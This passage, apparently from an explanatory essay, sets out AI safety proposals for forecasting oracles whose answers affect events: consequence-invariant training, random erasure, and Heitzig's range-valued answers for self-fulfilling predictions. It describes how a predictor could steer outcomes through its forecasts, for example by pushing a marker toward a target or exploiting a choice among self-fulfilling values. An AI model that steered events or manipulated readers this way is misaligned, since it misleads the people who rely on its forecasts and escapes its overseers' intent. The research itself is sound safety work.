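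Training must never reward the Predictor for what its forecasts bring about, so developers can't choose between saved versions of the model by comparing their errors after release. The Predictor may still learn to answer questions about the consequences of a forecast. Developers can add the real consequences to the records for a future training run, but the current run doesn't use them.

Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariant* training. If two futures share the same past and were equally likely under the starting assumptions, swapping them must not change how training proceeds. Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the forecast probability of a move right is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the actual probability. A predictor could therefore steer the marker toward +10 by forecasting "right" whenever the marker was below 10 and "left" whenever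 it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because it must steer equally toward −10. But it could still steer the marker to zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero unchanged.

Removing the reward for steering doesn't prove that a trained model won't steer. As Hudson warned, a model trained only on historical records may behave differently once its answers can affect events. Bengio and colleagues reply that causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which few possible Predictors would make. They prove that the chance of training a dangerous one is at most

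C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both quantities should be small but have not measured either. The result also leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

### Comparison with random erasure

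| | Random erasure | Consequence-invariant training |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Some withheld answers, an unpredictable draw and a secure automatic grader | Good records, a correct model of how people react, and training that never rewards consequences |
| What the answer describes | Events if nobody reads this answer | Events after people read the published answer |
| What it guarantees if its assumptions hold | An oracle that cares only about its current score gains nothing by influencing readers | Training gives no direct reward for influencing events, and a dangerous Predictor is unlikely |
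| Evidence about readers' reactions | None, because the oracle learns only from unread answers | Whatever the records contain |

Erasure produces its own evidence, while Scientist AI has to infer people's reactions from records, which can have hidden confounders. If newspapers mostly published alarming forecasts about banks that were already in trouble, the Predictor would have to work out how many of the later bank runs the forecasts caused. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts influence events and adding the results to the records. That would help only if people react similarly when the stakes are real.

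In both designs, earlier answers still influence later outcomes. Suppose Scientist AI publishes a forecast of a 90% chance of a run for each of 100 similar banks, and 90 of them have runs. If the next training records omit the forecasts, the new model will rate such banks as extremely fragile, which is the error of naive updating. If the records include the forecasts, the model can attribute some of the runs to them. But the records still won't show what would have happened after a 10% forecast, because no bank received one.

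Erasure removes the influence of the current answer but not of previous ones. If last year's forecast attracted investors who paid for a new factory, this year's profit will be higher even if nobody reads the new forecast. An oracle trained on erased answers will correctly include the factory in its prediction.

The two designs could also work together, with random erasures adding records of what happens without a forecast for Scientist AI to compare with what happens after one. But to learn how people react to different numbers, the operator would have to vary the published number at random. Some published forecasts would then be wrong by the system's own estimate, which is hard to justify for a system built to be honest.

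### When several answers would each come true

Heitzig worries about the choice that Bengio and colleagues leave to the Scaffold. In one example, a founder asks an oracle how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer too. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that number accurate. Any rule for choosing among them gives the system some control over the founder's future, and a capable system might learn to exploit it.

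In Heitzig's solution, the oracle reports a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on any part of it or ignored it altogether, so it includes the probability of success without a forecast. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition.

Suppose the startup has a 40% chance of success if nobody hears a forecast. Announcing 40% discourages people and lowers the chance to 31%. Announcing 31% instead lowers it to 23%, and so on toward 10%, the self-fulfilling value. If the oracle may report only an unbroken range, it reports 10% to 40%. Heitzig proves that the range always runs from the no-forecast outcome to the self-fulfilling value reached by these steps if two main conditions hold. A higher forecast must never lead to a lower chance of success, and announcing a range must never cause a reaction outside those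 that its individual values would cause.

The same rule would give the company a range from 6 to 10.5. The low end is the erased target, the company's profit if nobody reads a forecast. The high end is the result of repeated publication, the forecast that comes true when people read it. If the forecast had no effect on events, the range would shrink to a single number.

A range is less useful if the reader needs one number. The founder's range of 10% to 40% also leaves out 90%, although announcing 90% would make it come true and the founder would surely prefer it. Heitzig describes another version of the rule that includes every self-fulfilling value, but it gives a range of 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be much use to the founder. Somebody still has to choose between the versions, although they can do so before anyone asks a question.

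Like Scientist AI, Heitzig's oracle has to estimate how people would react to answers it never gives. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because an outcome follows only the answer the oracle reports.
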